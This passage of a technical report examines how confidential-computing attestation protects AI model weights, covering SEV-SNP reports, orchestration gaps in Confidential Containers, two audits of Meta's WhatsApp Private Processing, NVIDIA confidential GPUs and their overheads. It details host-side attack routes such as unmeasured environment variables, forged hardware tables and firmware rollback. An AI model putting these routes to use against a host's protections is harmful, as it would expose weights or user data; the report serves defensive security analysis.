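To withhold the weights from an old or altered server, a key service must be able to identify the server requesting them. It relies on the attestation report for this, but the report covers only part of what determines how the server will behave.

### What a valid report proves

On AMD's SEV-SNP, a report is essentially a signature over four values:

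report = Signₖ(m, v, p, d).

The measurement m identifies the image the host loaded at launch, v gives the version numbers of the processor's firmware, and p records the launch policy, such as a ban on debugging. The guest fills in d, which includes a hash of its public key. Each processor has its own signing key k, for which AMD issues a certificate.

A remote party that checks the signature and then connects with that public key learns that a genuine AMD processor loaded the image with measurement m and that software in that virtual machine held the private key when it requested the report. This combination of attestation and TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, is called RA-TLS.

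The formula does not cover code quality or the files, settings and commands that reach the guest after launch. It also has no date, so a remote party can tell that a report is recent only if d includes a random number supplied by that party.

The attestation report also does not show where the machine is. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, an audit by the consultancy NCC Group, that RA-TLS shows the expected software is running on the expected kind of hardware, but not who owns that hardware. AMD's certificate does identify the individual processor, but a verifier needs a separate list to know who owns it.

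### What the orchestrator can change

Inputs that arrive after launch are a particular problem for CoCo because it can start every customer's pod from the same guest image, so a database and a model server may have the same measurement. The container image, settings and storage that make a pod a model server arrive later, through Kubernetes and the software under it, and the host controls both.

Liu and colleagues found that CoCo did not check what the host mounted into the guest's file system. A host could supply an encrypted container image this way, and software in the guest would decrypt it. The host could then read the contents and modify the container's files, which might change what the program did. They recommend that the agent in the guest verify each volume and include it in the attestation evidence.

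A host can also alter the container image. An image is a stack of layers, and a file in an upper layer hides any file of the same name below it. The host can therefore replace a program without touching the original copy, by adding a layer or changing the order of the layers. Changing the configuration file can have a similar effect. The altered program then runs inside the TEE like any other.

Administrators of ordinary Kubernetes clusters routinely use "kubectl exec" to run a command inside a running container and "kubectl logs" to retrieve the container's output. Liu and colleagues report that an untrusted host could use "kubectl exec" to run any command it liked, and "kubectl logs" to collect debugging information that might include input and output operations and call stacks. For a model owner, "kubectl exec" is worse than any of the published side channels, because weights are unencrypted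 inside the TEE and a command with sufficient privileges could copy them out.

The last finding is that a malicious controller can give two copies of a service the same number. Kubernetes numbers the copies, and a database such as MySQL can use the number to choose each copy's role, so that copy 0 is the leader and the rest follow it. If the controller starts two copies numbered 0, both run the right code and would pass attestation, but having two leaders, much like a fork, endangers the integrity of the data. Servers that only read a fixed set of weights have no leader and would be unaffected, although a shared count of requests could become inaccurate.

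The evidence for these findings is uneven. The unverified mount has a bug number in the study, while the orchestration problems are mostly observations about the design, supported by tests or by vulnerabilities others had published. Some of those vulnerabilities let an attacker take over the host, which is serious for an ordinary cluster but gives the attacker little new here, because a TEE's threat model already assumes a hostile host.

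### Containers that share a TEE

CoCo protects a whole pod, so the hardware does not isolate the containers within it from each other. Liu and colleagues describe earlier work by Valdez and colleagues (2024) in which a malicious container read the process memory of another container in the same pod and passed it to the host. Memory encryption did not prevent this because both containers were inside the protected pod. The attack succeeded because containers in a pod could see too much of each other's processes, and because the control interface did not check who was authorised to do what.

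The same work examined a CoCo management call that sets the guest's clock. If the host can make this call, it can set the clock to the wrong time, and the guest may then accept an expired certificate or a withdrawn release.

For a model server, the first problem is fairly simple to fix. The owner can restrict the pod to containers they have approved, but something inside the TEE has to enforce that rule.

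### Policies, split commands and whole clusters

CoCo's developers have proposed an execution policy in which the tenant specifies what the guest agent may do. The attestation report includes a hash of the policy, and the agent rejects any command the policy does not authorise. If the host substitutes a more permissive policy, the hash changes and the key service can withhold the key.

Liu and colleagues consider this too rigid for some uses because it ties key release to one specific policy. If a container image needs an urgent patch, the owner has to revise the policy and then the rules for releasing keys. For an owner of valuable weights, this rigidity seems mostly a benefit, because no new code gets the key without the owner's approval. But the owner also has to withdraw the old policy, or the host can keep running the unpatched version.

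Another proposal divides the commands between host and owner. The host may create and delete pods, which it must do to manage its machines, but only the owner may run commands inside them. Liu and colleagues object that nobody has shown that the host's remaining commands are safe. The request to create a pod, for example, carries the image and settings, which the host can alter. Splitting the commands therefore seems to complement an execution policy and could not replace one.

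Neither proposal deals with duplicate leaders, because each pod checks only itself. Confidential Kubernetes does, at least in principle, by enclosing the cluster's management software as well. Constellation, for instance, runs the whole Kubernetes stack in confidential virtual machines and encrypts the traffic between them. This adds all of that software to the trusted computing base. It also helps only if the model owner trusts whoever administers the cluster, because a legitimate administrator could still issue the same commands.

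### Two audits of a deployed service

The WhatsApp summariser runs on a system that Meta calls Private Processing. WhatsApp normally encrypts messages so that only the participants' phones can read them, and Meta promises that the summariser won't expose them to Meta either. Meta runs the machines, so the system must resist attackers including Meta's own staff. The system protects the users' data. Meta does not need to hide the weights from itself, but the phone's checks are much the same as those a key service would make before releasing weights.

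A phone reaches the service through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which hides the phone's network address. The phone connects to a front-end confidential virtual machine (CVM) and checks its attestation. The front end checks the attestation of the CVMs that run the models, then forwards the phone's messages to them.

Two firms audited Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp in 2025 with access to its source code. At Trail of Bits, six consultants spent 12 engineer-weeks on the main review. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports 28 findings: eight of high severity, four medium, four low and twelve informational. Four of the high-severity findings show how a valid attestation report can mislead the party that checks it.

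#### Settings loaded after the measurement

When a CVM started, the host gave it a disk with configuration files and certificates, which the measurement did not cover. One file set environment variables, the named settings that programs inherit when they start, and the CVM used it without checking the contents. Some environment variables make Linux load extra code into a program. A host could therefore have run its own code inside the TEE with full privileges, while the phone still received a valid report.

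Meta now accepts only a fixed list of variables, and each value is limited to 50 letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes. The settings are still not measured. Bakos Lang and colleagues explain that the settings describe Meta's internal infrastructure, which can change quickly, so including them in the attestation would be impractical. Strict checking is the best option after measurement, and a model owner will probably need it too, since few servers can run without any local settings.

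#### Hardware tables outside the measurement

An operating system learns what devices a machine has from a set of ACPI tables. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor supplies these tables. They can contain small programs that the guest's kernel runs as it starts, and these programs can read and write memory. SEV-SNP's launch measurement did not include the tables because they are not part of the guest's initial memory, so a malicious hypervisor could have used a false table to reach the guest's unencrypted data.

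Meta replaced the bootloader with one based on Stage 0, from Google's Project Oak. The measurement now includes the expected hash of the table, and the bootloader checks that the table the hypervisor supplies matches that hash.

#### Patch levels that the firmware reports about itself

AMD fixes flaws in its firmware, so a verifier needs to know which version a processor is running. The version appears in the attestation report, which the firmware fills in, and in the certificate for the signing key, which AMD signs.

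The two can differ if an attacker controls old, flawed firmware. The processor derives its signing key from a secret s in the chip and the firmware version v:

kᵥ = F(s, v).

Firmware at one version can derive the keys for older versions but not for newer ones. Compromised firmware can therefore write a false, newer number in the report, but it has to sign with an old key, and AMD's certificate for that key reveals the true version. The phone checked only the number in the report. The correct check is

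v(report) = v(certificate) ≥ v(minimum),

and Meta added it. AMD had built this protection against firmware rollback into the hardware, but it does nothing unless the verifier looks at the certificate.

#### Reports without freshness

The attestation report covered the CVM's public key but no random number from the phone, so the CVM could present the same report to any number of phones. An attacker who extracted the private key could then have impersonated the service from an ordinary computer. Meta fixed this by having the CVM include in the report a random value that every phone already sends at the start of a TLS connection. The phone now rejects a report with any other value.

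This fix protects messages better than it protects weights. After a single compromise, freshness protects everyone who connects later, but it can't help if the attacker has already copied the weights.

### What Meta fixed

By the final version of the audit in August 2025, Meta had resolved 16 of the 28 findings, partly resolved four and left eight unresolved. According to Trail of Bits' later article for developers, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, Meta patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. The audit, however, lists two of the eight high-severity findings as only partly resolved.

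One of the two partly resolved findings is that the phone accepted a report from any genuine AMD processor, even one outside Meta's data centres whose signing key an attacker had extracted. Meta now records each processor's identity when the machine first joins the service and publishes a hash of the processor's certificate in an outside log. Outsiders can see which processors Meta has listed, but they can't confirm that those processors are intact or where they are. The other finding is that outsiders could not rebuild the CVM images from source code.

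The eight unresolved findings all had low or informational ratings, and Meta gave a reason for each. It considered some attacks too difficult relative to what they would reveal, such as the length of the model's answers. It said work was under way on others, such as quantum-resistant encryption.

One of the eight deserves more attention from a model owner than its low rating suggests. Meta's hash for a private artefact, such as a folder of model weights or prompts, covered the contents of the files in order but not their names:

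h = H(H(file₁), H(file₂), …).

Someone could therefore rename files without changing their order, and the hash would still match even though the server would treat the files differently. Hess and colleagues recommended packing the folder into a single archive and hashing that. Meta answered that these artefacts contain no executable code and that its internal controls limit the risk. It had already stopped loading models from a file format that can run code. That answer is reasonable for Meta's service, but an owner who releases weights to someone else's machines has no such controls. Including the file names in the hash also takes almost no extra work.

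In another low-severity finding, which Meta did fix, the CVM compared the private artefacts with their approved hashes, but if the comparison failed, it printed an error and started the service anyway. Trail of Bits observe that negative testing, which means deliberately supplying wrong inputs, could have caught many of the problems the audit found.

### How the second audit compares

NCC Group's review took 115 person-days in the first half of 2025. Bakos Lang and colleagues reported 21 findings, of which three were medium risk, 14 low risk and four informational. Meta fixed 16, accepted the risk of four, and left one for planned development. One of the medium-risk findings was that a hypervisor could attach network interfaces to the CVM, which could have carried private data out. Another was that Meta itself distributed the keys that phones use to encrypt traffic to its gateway, so it could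 have singled out particular users by giving them different keys. Fastly now distributes the keys.

The two firms often found the same problem, but they rated it very differently:

| Problem | Hess and colleagues | Bakos Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware version not checked against AMD's certificate | High | Low |
| Settings outside the measurement | High | Low |
| No check that the processor belongs to Meta | High | Low |
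| Old CVM images accepted indefinitely | Informational | Medium |
| Length of answers visible | Low | Informational |

The ratings differ partly because Trail of Bits rates severity and difficulty separately, while NCC Group combines them in one score, which lowers the rating of a damaging attack that is hard to carry out. The firms also saw different consequences of the unmeasured settings. Bakos Lang and colleagues were concerned about altered network addresses and ports, while Hess and colleagues noticed that the same file could load code. A model owner should probably pay more attention to the severity ratings, since someone trying to steal a leading model may be willing to carry out a difficult attack.

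Accepting old images lets a host roll the service back to a version with a known flaw. Meta's remedy was to make approvals expire, which requires a trustworthy clock, and the hypervisor controls the clock of an ordinary guest. When one CVM checks another, it therefore uses the later of two times, its own and the one that the user's phone sent:

t = max(t(CVM), t(phone)), and t − t(approval) ≤ L,

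where L is how long an approval lasts. The host would benefit from setting the clock back, but the phone's time prevents that. Setting it forward only makes the CVM reject good images, which is an outage. On 10 April, Bakos Lang and colleagues recorded a limit of 90 days for every kind of artefact. Hess and colleagues, who began checking the fixes about two weeks later, recorded three weeks for CVM images.

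### Transparency logs and reproducible builds

A phone can't store the correct measurement permanently, because the measurement changes with every update. Instead, Meta submits the hash of each release to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which records it in a log and signs it. The phone accepts a CVM only if its measurement has such a signature. Cloudflare does not vouch for the code. The log is useful because Meta also commits to releasing the corresponding images, so researchers can inspect what phones have trusted.

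The log makes a malicious release discoverable if somebody examines the image and can understand it, but it does not prevent the release. When Hess and colleagues first looked, they thought a single Meta engineer could probably have inserted malicious code without anyone finding it. The images contained prebuilt binary files, and an engineer had compiled the bootloader by hand. Changing one instruction in one program might be enough to create a backdoor.

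Reproducible builds are the standard remedy because they let a reviewer read the source instead of reverse-engineering the binary. Meta made partial progress toward this by automating its builds and recording the hashes of the components it uses. This gives Meta's own reviewers better control, but in 2025 outsiders still could not reproduce the full images.

The phone also has to check which log an approval comes from. Meta keeps separate logs for different kinds of artefact, and the phone originally accepted an approval from any of them, including unmonitored test logs. Hess and colleagues rated this high severity, and Meta fixed it by giving phones a list of trusted logs.

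The log itself is still weaker than a conventional transparency log, whose entries form a Merkle tree so that an outsider can check that a release is in the log. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that Meta's documents used the vocabulary of such logs, although the system appeared to have only signatures from Cloudflare. In a footnote to its white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026), Meta now acknowledges that this is a simple log without a Merkle tree. Users therefore have to trust that Cloudflare would not secretly sign something for Meta. Meta argues that an attack would need two companies to collude. That is a real obstacle, but Bakos Lang and colleagues note that Cloudflare's contract is with Meta, and that users ultimately depend on Cloudflare's concern for its reputation.

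To protect weights, the owner may not need a public log. The key service can keep a private list of approved measurements and refuse all others. Reproducible builds would still help when the operator or a supplier builds part of the image.

### The design in October 2026

The white paper's latest version describes how Meta extends the attestation from the launch image to what the host supplies later:

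1. The AMD Secure Processor measures the firmware, the kernel, the initial file system and the kernel's command line.
2. The initial file system contains the expected hash of the main file system, and checks it.
3. A loader in the main file system receives further packages from the host. It compares each one's hash with a manifest and with the signed approval from the log.
4. For each connection, an attestation agent creates a new key pair. It collects the phone's random number and all the approvals into a bundle.
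5. The agent puts hashes of the public key and the bundle in the report's free field, and the Secure Processor signs the result.

In the notation used above, d now covers the random number n and the approvals a₁, a₂, … as well as the public key:

d = (H(public key), H(n, a₁, a₂, …)).

The processor still measures only the launch image. The signature covers the later packages because code in that image checked them, so a bug in the loader would undermine everything after step 2. The CVM loads its container once, when it starts, and Meta has to reset the machine to change it, so a host can't swap the container after the check.

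Meta's CVMs now keep time with newer SEV-SNP features, which give the guest a counter of elapsed time that the hypervisor can't influence. Each CVM sets its clock at startup from an authenticated time server. Approvals for CVM images expire after weeks, and approvals for models after months. Meta publishes a list of revoked artefacts every three hours, and each list's signature expires after 24 hours.

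Production CVMs have no console or remote login. Operators get a small set of diagnostic functions, some of them rate-limited, and the attestation covers the program that provides them. Log messages leave the CVM only if they match an approved pattern, and the patterns are part of the measured image. A service at this scale needs some way to find faults, and these restricted tools are a practical alternative to "kubectl exec" and "kubectl logs".

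Meta's CVMs can export logs without restriction between launch and the creation of the connection key. That is acceptable when the secret is the users' messages, because they have not arrived yet. A server that hides its weights from the host would have to start filtering its logs before it received the key to the weights.

The white paper is Meta's own description, and the 2025 audits examined earlier code. The paper is good evidence that Meta understood the audits' findings and designed around them, but weaker evidence that the newer parts, such as the package loader, have no gaps.

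### Faults of the implementation or of the model

Trail of Bits concludes that the problems in WhatsApp's service were "implementation and deployment gaps" and not fundamental flaws in the TEE model. This seems right for the four findings explained above. Meta fixed each one in software without changing the processors, and in two cases the hardware already offered the necessary protection but the software didn't use it.

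But the evidence as a whole is less favorable to the TEE model than this conclusion suggests. SEV-SNP measures the guest's initial memory and leaves everything else to the developer, although an ordinary guest kernel will act on tables, settings and devices that the host supplies later. CoCo's developers, working on a different system, left similar gaps, and Trail of Bits expects other deployments to repeat these mistakes. Competent teams keep making the same kind of error, so the design is probably at least partly the cause, even if each error has a local fix.

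Some problems also have no complete software fix. For instance, a guest can't determine where its processor is physically located, so Meta has to keep an inventory. Bakos Lang and colleagues add that the system's guarantees depend mainly on AMD's and NVIDIA's technologies, which they describe as fairly new and as having an imperfect record.

Meta has large security teams, and it still took two outside firms to find these gaps before launch. Neither firm's list was complete, since the hardware tables appear only in Trail of Bits' findings and the network interfaces only in NCC Group's. A smaller operator that assembles a confidential service from standard parts and skips such a review will probably have some of the same gaps.

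### The signatures underneath

Attestation rests on public-key signatures. According to Bakos Lang and colleagues, the processor's key appears to use ECDSA, an elliptic-curve scheme, with the standard curve P-384. AMD's certificates higher in the chain use RSA with 4,096-bit keys. Anyone who could forge signatures under either scheme could produce a convincing report without owning a TEE. AMD's certificates for individual processors last seven years, and AMD offers no way to revoke just one of them, so a verifier can exclude a particular processor only by keeping its own list.

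In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so it is not publicly known whether attestation signatures are affected.

Forged signatures would be dangerous only from the day someone could produce them, because a verifier can stop accepting the old scheme. But an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later. Hess and colleagues raised this about users' messages, and Meta replied that it was working on the transition to quantum-resistant methods. The same concern applies to key release, because the host carries the message containing the key to the weights and can keep a copy of it along with the encrypted weights. How much this matters depends on how long the model stays valuable, but an owner can avoid the question by using quantum-resistant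 encryption for key release from the start.

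## Extending the boundary to GPUs

Attestation of a CVM covers a processor and its memory, but most of a large model's computation runs on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a separate chip with its own memory. That memory holds the weights while the server runs, along with the activations, which are the intermediate results for each prompt. If the model needs several GPUs, the activations also cross the links between them for every token.

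On an ordinary server, the host's administrators can read and change a GPU's memory and control registers, as Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. The GPU exposes both through PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and its devices.

A model owner could avoid GPUs, but only for small models. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 entirely on Intel processors. The 70-billion-weight version did not fit in one processor's memory, and on two processors it was slower than their target of one token every 200 milliseconds, roughly reading speed. For the 7-billion-weight version, a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as a processor, but the difference disappeared once the server handled 128 requests at a time.

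### Three ways to attach an accelerator

An accelerator is any chip built for a model's arithmetic, including a GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three ways to include one in a confidential system:

| Design | Who holds the plaintext | What the owner must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator with its own TEE, supplied end to end | The accelerator | The accelerator, its firmware and its attestation |
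| Accelerator with its own TEE, supplied through a processor TEE | The accelerator and the processor TEE | Both chips, their firmware and all the software in the processor TEE |
| Accelerator without its own TEE, attached to a processor TEE | The accelerator, the processor TEE and the link between them | All of the above, plus the link and whatever keeps the host away from the accelerator |

In the end-to-end design, the key service sends the key to the accelerator and the processor only forwards ciphertext, which gives the smallest TCB. This design seems better suited to weights than to prompts, because a processor normally has to turn the prompt into tokens first.

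In the second design, software in the processor TEE decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the accelerator.

The third design works with accelerators that have no confidential mode. The hardware can reserve the accelerator for the TEE, for instance by letting only the TEE's processor cores access it. Or the whole virtual machine can be the TEE, with the accelerator inside it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is "not airtight", because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. The accelerator still needs memory encryption, isolation and a way to disable debugging.

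NVIDIA uses the second design. Its GPUs provide confidential computing only when paired with a CVM on an Intel TDX or AMD SEV processor.

### From reset to encrypted transfers

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation of GPUs, which includes the H100, and continued it in Blackwell, which includes the B200. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) describe the process in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, the company's white paper, and Gu and colleagues reconstructed many of the details on an H100:

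1. The operator selects confidential mode and resets the GPU, which makes the setting take effect.
2. Several small processors on the GPU start in sequence, and each accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The driver in the CVM supplies some of this firmware through unprotected memory, so the signature check is what protects it. A firewall blocks the host from most control registers and from the protected part of GPU memory.
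3. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret through a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which works even though the host can watch the messages. They derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic. The list for an H100 adds up to 44 keys.
4. Software in the CVM requests the GPU's attestation report. The GPU signs it with a key derived from a secret fused into the chip and from measurements of its firmware. The software follows the certificates back to NVIDIA's root, asks an NVIDIA service whether any have been revoked, and compares the report's measurements with NVIDIA's published values.
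5. If everything matches, the CVM can mark the GPU as ready. Only then can programs run on it.
6. To send weights or prompts, software in the CVM encrypts them and places the ciphertext in shared memory, in an area called a bounce buffer. The GPU copies the ciphertext and decrypts it into protected memory. Results return the same way. Each message has an authentication code and uses the next value of a counter, so the GPU rejects altered or replayed messages.
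7. Before the CVM shuts down, a reset deletes the keys and wipes the GPU's memory.

The check in step 4 runs inside the CVM, so a remote model owner has to confirm that it happened. The key service can require a measured image that always performs the check, or it can examine the GPU's report itself along with the processor's. Both methods rely on the GPU's report being genuine. A later section covers forged GPU attestation.

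Large models also use NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. On Hopper, one CVM can control eight GPUs, but the NVLink traffic between them is unencrypted. Gu and colleagues attribute the lack of encryption to performance. It probably matters more for users' data than for weights, because each GPU receives its share of the weights over encrypted PCIe and then exchanges mostly activations with the others. Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic for up to eight GPUs.

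Hopper does not encrypt the GPU's own memory, and it is less clear whether Blackwell does. Chrapek and colleagues write that it does, but Nertney and Mandakolathur present encrypted NVLink as the change from Hopper and don't describe a mechanism for encrypting memory. On both generations, the firewall keeps the host's software out of GPU memory. Memory encryption would help against someone who opens the chip package to probe it, an attack NVIDIA excludes from its threat model.

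### A closed design and one outside look

With a GPU attached, the TCB includes the CPU and its firmware, everything in the CVM, and NVIDIA's drivers and libraries. On the GPU, it includes the processors that handle boot, control and security, and the engines that copy and encrypt data. The owner also relies on NVIDIA to sign firmware, protect the keys it puts in the chips, publish correct reference values and revoke bad certificates. The hypervisor and the server's remote-management controller are outside the TCB. If an attacker takes over the CVM, the GPU's protections no longer help, because the CVM has full control of the GPU.

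Confidential mode also disables the GPU's debugging port and performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. NVIDIA provides a development mode that keeps the encryption but restores the counters, so an owner should not allow it in production.

Most of this system is closed. Gu and colleagues, at IBM Research and Ohio State University, modified the open-source drivers to record what passed through them, and observed the closed parts from outside. They tested one H100 at a time on an AMD server and reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

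The firewall hid nearly all the control registers. The researchers read about 4.2 million positions, and 1,042 still returned a value other than zero or an error. NVIDIA does not document what these registers do, so outsiders can't judge whether exposing them is safe.

The driver encrypted the contents of its commands to the GPU's control processor, but left the queue positions and headers readable. A host could therefore see when commands were sent, and might repeat, skip or reorder some of them by changing the positions. The signals that confirm the GPU has wiped a piece of memory had no protection against tampering. The duration of some transfers also revealed their approximate size. Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the exposed fields and making the timing less informative.

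None of these findings exposes weights or prompts to the host. But the researchers could not inspect the path that carries both, because it runs through CUDA, NVIDIA's closed software for running programs on GPUs. They saw CUDA fetch the expected keys and had to infer the rest.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that copying 8.25 GiB from a GPU to the CPU involved 17,505 decryption calls covering 8.44 GiB. This suggests that CUDA encrypts bulk data, but it doesn't show how well CUDA protects the smaller messages that specify which calculations the GPU should run.

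### Measured costs

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which benefits from low overhead figures, but their method is good because each comparison used the same machine, disks and GPUs and changed only whether the protection was on. The table combines their results with those of Chrapek and colleagues. For the B200 tests, the load is the number of simultaneous requests, which is close to the batch size.

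| Model | Hardware | Load | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Intel processor, SGX | Batch of 6 | 4.80–6.15% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Llama 2 | Intel processor, TDX | Batch of 6 | 5.51–10.68% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | One H100 | Range of batch and prompt sizes | 4.4–7.5%, lower at larger sizes | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B, standard serving software | One B200 | 16 to 64 requests | 34.4–38.9% | Asad and Grunseid |
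| Qwen2.5-72B, modified serving software | One B200 | 1 to 32 requests | Under 1% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion weights | One B200 | 16 to 64 requests | 2.8% falling to 1.7% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | Four B200s | 32 requests | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | Eight B200s | 32 requests | 2.8–3.6% | Asad and Grunseid |

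Chrapek and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B and four other models of similar size on Intel's TEEs, and found overheads of 3.1–13.1%. When a model was spread over two processors, the overhead rose to 12–24% with TDX and as high as 230% with SGX.

Other vendors' figures for Blackwell cover a similar range. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of unprotected performance, which is consistent with the better results in the table. Tinfoil (2026) instead measured the delay between tokens. Protection increased this delay by about 1% with serving software adapted to confidential mode. Without that software, the increase was about 30% on a busy GPU and over 100% when the server had few requests.

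Training slows down more. Asad and Grunseid found that most training steps on eight B200s took 11–13% longer, or 24% longer with one 8-bit number format. Tinfoil reported that training throughput fell by 18–32%.

### Where the time goes

The GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed in confidential mode. The delays come from communication, first between the processor and the GPU.

The processor sends the GPU a series of commands for each new token. On a B200, each command took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, a difference of about 12. If a step needs n commands and normally takes time t, the extra time as a share of the step is

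n × 12 µs ÷ t.

Asad and Grunseid tested Qwen3.5-9B with a batch of eight. Each step needed about 185 commands and took 4.51 milliseconds without protection. Protection added 2.28 milliseconds, so each step took 50% longer and the server produced a third fewer tokens per second. A 22-millisecond step with the same number of commands would have taken only about 10% longer.

This is why the overhead tends to shrink for larger models and batches: each command starts more arithmetic, while its fixed delay stays the same. But larger models can still have a high overhead, because they usually have more layers and so need more commands. A CUDA graph reduces the overhead more reliably by recording a sequence of commands and submitting them all at once. In a synthetic test with 181 commands per step, protection made the step take 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one.

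The heavy loss for Qwen3-8B came instead from the GPU waiting while each new token was copied back to the processor. Serving software normally makes this copy while the GPU starts on the next token, but in confidential mode the copy has to finish first. In a single-GPU test, moving the copy to a separate thread cut the time per token from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, the same as without protection. In June 2026 this change was not yet standard in the main serving programs, so an operator who installs one unmodified may see a slowdown of a third or more.

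NVLink encryption slows communication between GPUs, and better software can't entirely remove the slowdown. It reduced bandwidth by 10–18% and raised the delay for small messages from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. How much this slows a model depends on how the operator divides the work among the GPUs. In tensor parallelism, the GPUs share the calculations within each layer and have to combine their results before continuing. Processing a prompt moves a lot of data at once, while generating a token moves little. With MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs and prompts of 1,024 tokens, the performance loss was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens but 1.1% for answers of 2,048. Single runs varied by about two percentage points, so only the trend is reliable.

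Using four GPUs for MiniMax instead of eight roughly halved the overhead and kept 94% of the throughput. Longer prompts can raise or lower the overhead. When two GPUs shared each attention calculation (the step that relates tokens to one another), the overhead grew from 9.0% at 4,000 tokens to 14.5% at 32,000. For Qwen3.5-397B, which ran each attention calculation on a single GPU, it fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range. The largest models therefore have low overhead only if the operator limits the traffic between GPUs.

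Loading the weights is much slower under encryption, but it happens once. Asad and Grunseid give two speeds for the protected PCIe path, about 10 gigabytes per second in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 without protection. Sending a terabyte through one channel would take between about 100 and 290 seconds. Each GPU has its own channel, so a server with eight GPUs could load its weights faster. A server that kept part of the model in processor memory would have to repeat these slow transfers.

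### Models spread over many machines

A B200 GPU has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight of them hold 1,464 gigabytes, enough for a trillion weights at one byte each with some room for conversations. A model with several trillion weights would need more machines or a more compact number format. Operators also spread smaller models over several machines for efficiency. For example, one group of machines may process prompts and then have to send its intermediate results to another group, which generates the answers.

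Network cards normally read and write GPU memory directly, a technique called GPUDirect RDMA. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks this, so data has to pass from the GPU to the processor, across the network to the other processor, and into the other GPU, with encryption at each stage. For confidential H100 machines, Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second, compared with 40 normally. At those rates, transferring ten gigabytes of intermediate results would take over three seconds instead of a quarter of a second. Protecting the network connection itself can add up to 90% more overhead.

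Asad and Grunseid did not measure transfers between machines, so their low single-digit figures apply only to models that run on one server.

A standard called TDISP could remove much of this overhead. It lets a CVM check a device and then give it direct access to private memory over an encrypted link, without bounce buffers. If both the GPU and the network card supported TDISP, direct transfers between machines could work again, but the card would become part of the TCB. The processor, the device, the drivers and any PCIe switch between the processor and the device must all support the standard. Linux added the first parts of TDISP support in version 6.19, in February 2026, but NVIDIA's version 590 driver still used bounce buffers for both Hopper and Blackwell.

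NVIDIA also offers a larger boundary. According to its product page, the Vera Rubin NVL72 combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in a single protected domain and encrypts the links between them. VentureBeat calls it the first platform to do this for a whole rack. It would let much larger models run without using the ordinary network. The outside analysis by Gu and colleagues covers only the H100, so it doesn't show how well the rack's design works.

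Splitting a model across several machines also complicates key release. The owner has to check every machine that receives part of the weights, and the machines have to check one another before they exchange activations. Otherwise, the host could add a machine of its own to the group and collect whatever the others send it.

### Google's and Amazon's accelerators

Google builds its own accelerator, the TPU, and Amazon builds Trainium. In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues described NVIDIA's accelerator TEE as the only one reaching the market on a large scale, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic used an NVIDIA GPU as their example of an accelerator with its own TEE.

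For Amazon's cloud, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe the Nitro System, which Amazon designed to give its own operators no access to customers' machines. Amazon promises this in its service terms, and an outside firm has reviewed the design. For Google's cloud, they list confidential virtual machines and Confidential Space, a service that runs attested containers. These protections apply to the machine around an accelerator. An owner would still need to know whether a TPU or Trainium chip can sign a report about itself and encrypt its links before treating it like an NVIDIA GPU. Without these features, the chip fits the third design, in which the owner also has to trust the link and the system that controls access to it.

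Who makes the chip also matters. On a rented NVIDIA server, the host and the GPU's manufacturer are different companies. A model owner who rents a TPU from Google or a Trainium chip from Amazon depends on one company for both, so trusting the chip's attestation would mean trusting the host.

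## When the host can touch the hardware

A remote intruder who takes over a cloud company's network can control the kernel and hypervisor on every server, but can't physically reach the memory modules. The data centre's owner can, and so can a technician with a key to the room or a customer running a licensed model on its own premises. They can open the case and observe or disturb the signals between the chips.

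The chip makers exclude most attacks by people with physical access from their threat models. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) describes physical attacks as "out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also describes attacks on the memory connections as "out of scope", and NVIDIA excludes attacks that involve opening and probing a GPU's package. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that users therefore have to trust the machine's location, which attestation does not identify.

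Intel's technical paper *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing* (2026) states the limits most exactly. It rates SGX and TDX in cryptographic integrity mode, which adds a short authentication tag to each 64-byte line of memory, and in logical integrity mode, which has no such tag.

| Protection of memory | Against host software, both modes | Against physical attack, logical integrity | Against physical attack, cryptographic integrity |
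|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Integrity | Yes | No | Partial |
| Protection from replay | Yes | No | No |

"Partial" confidentiality means that the encryption protects data from someone who sees the ciphertext only once, for example after a forced restart, but not from someone who can watch the ciphertext as the data changes.

### Why servers have weaker memory encryption

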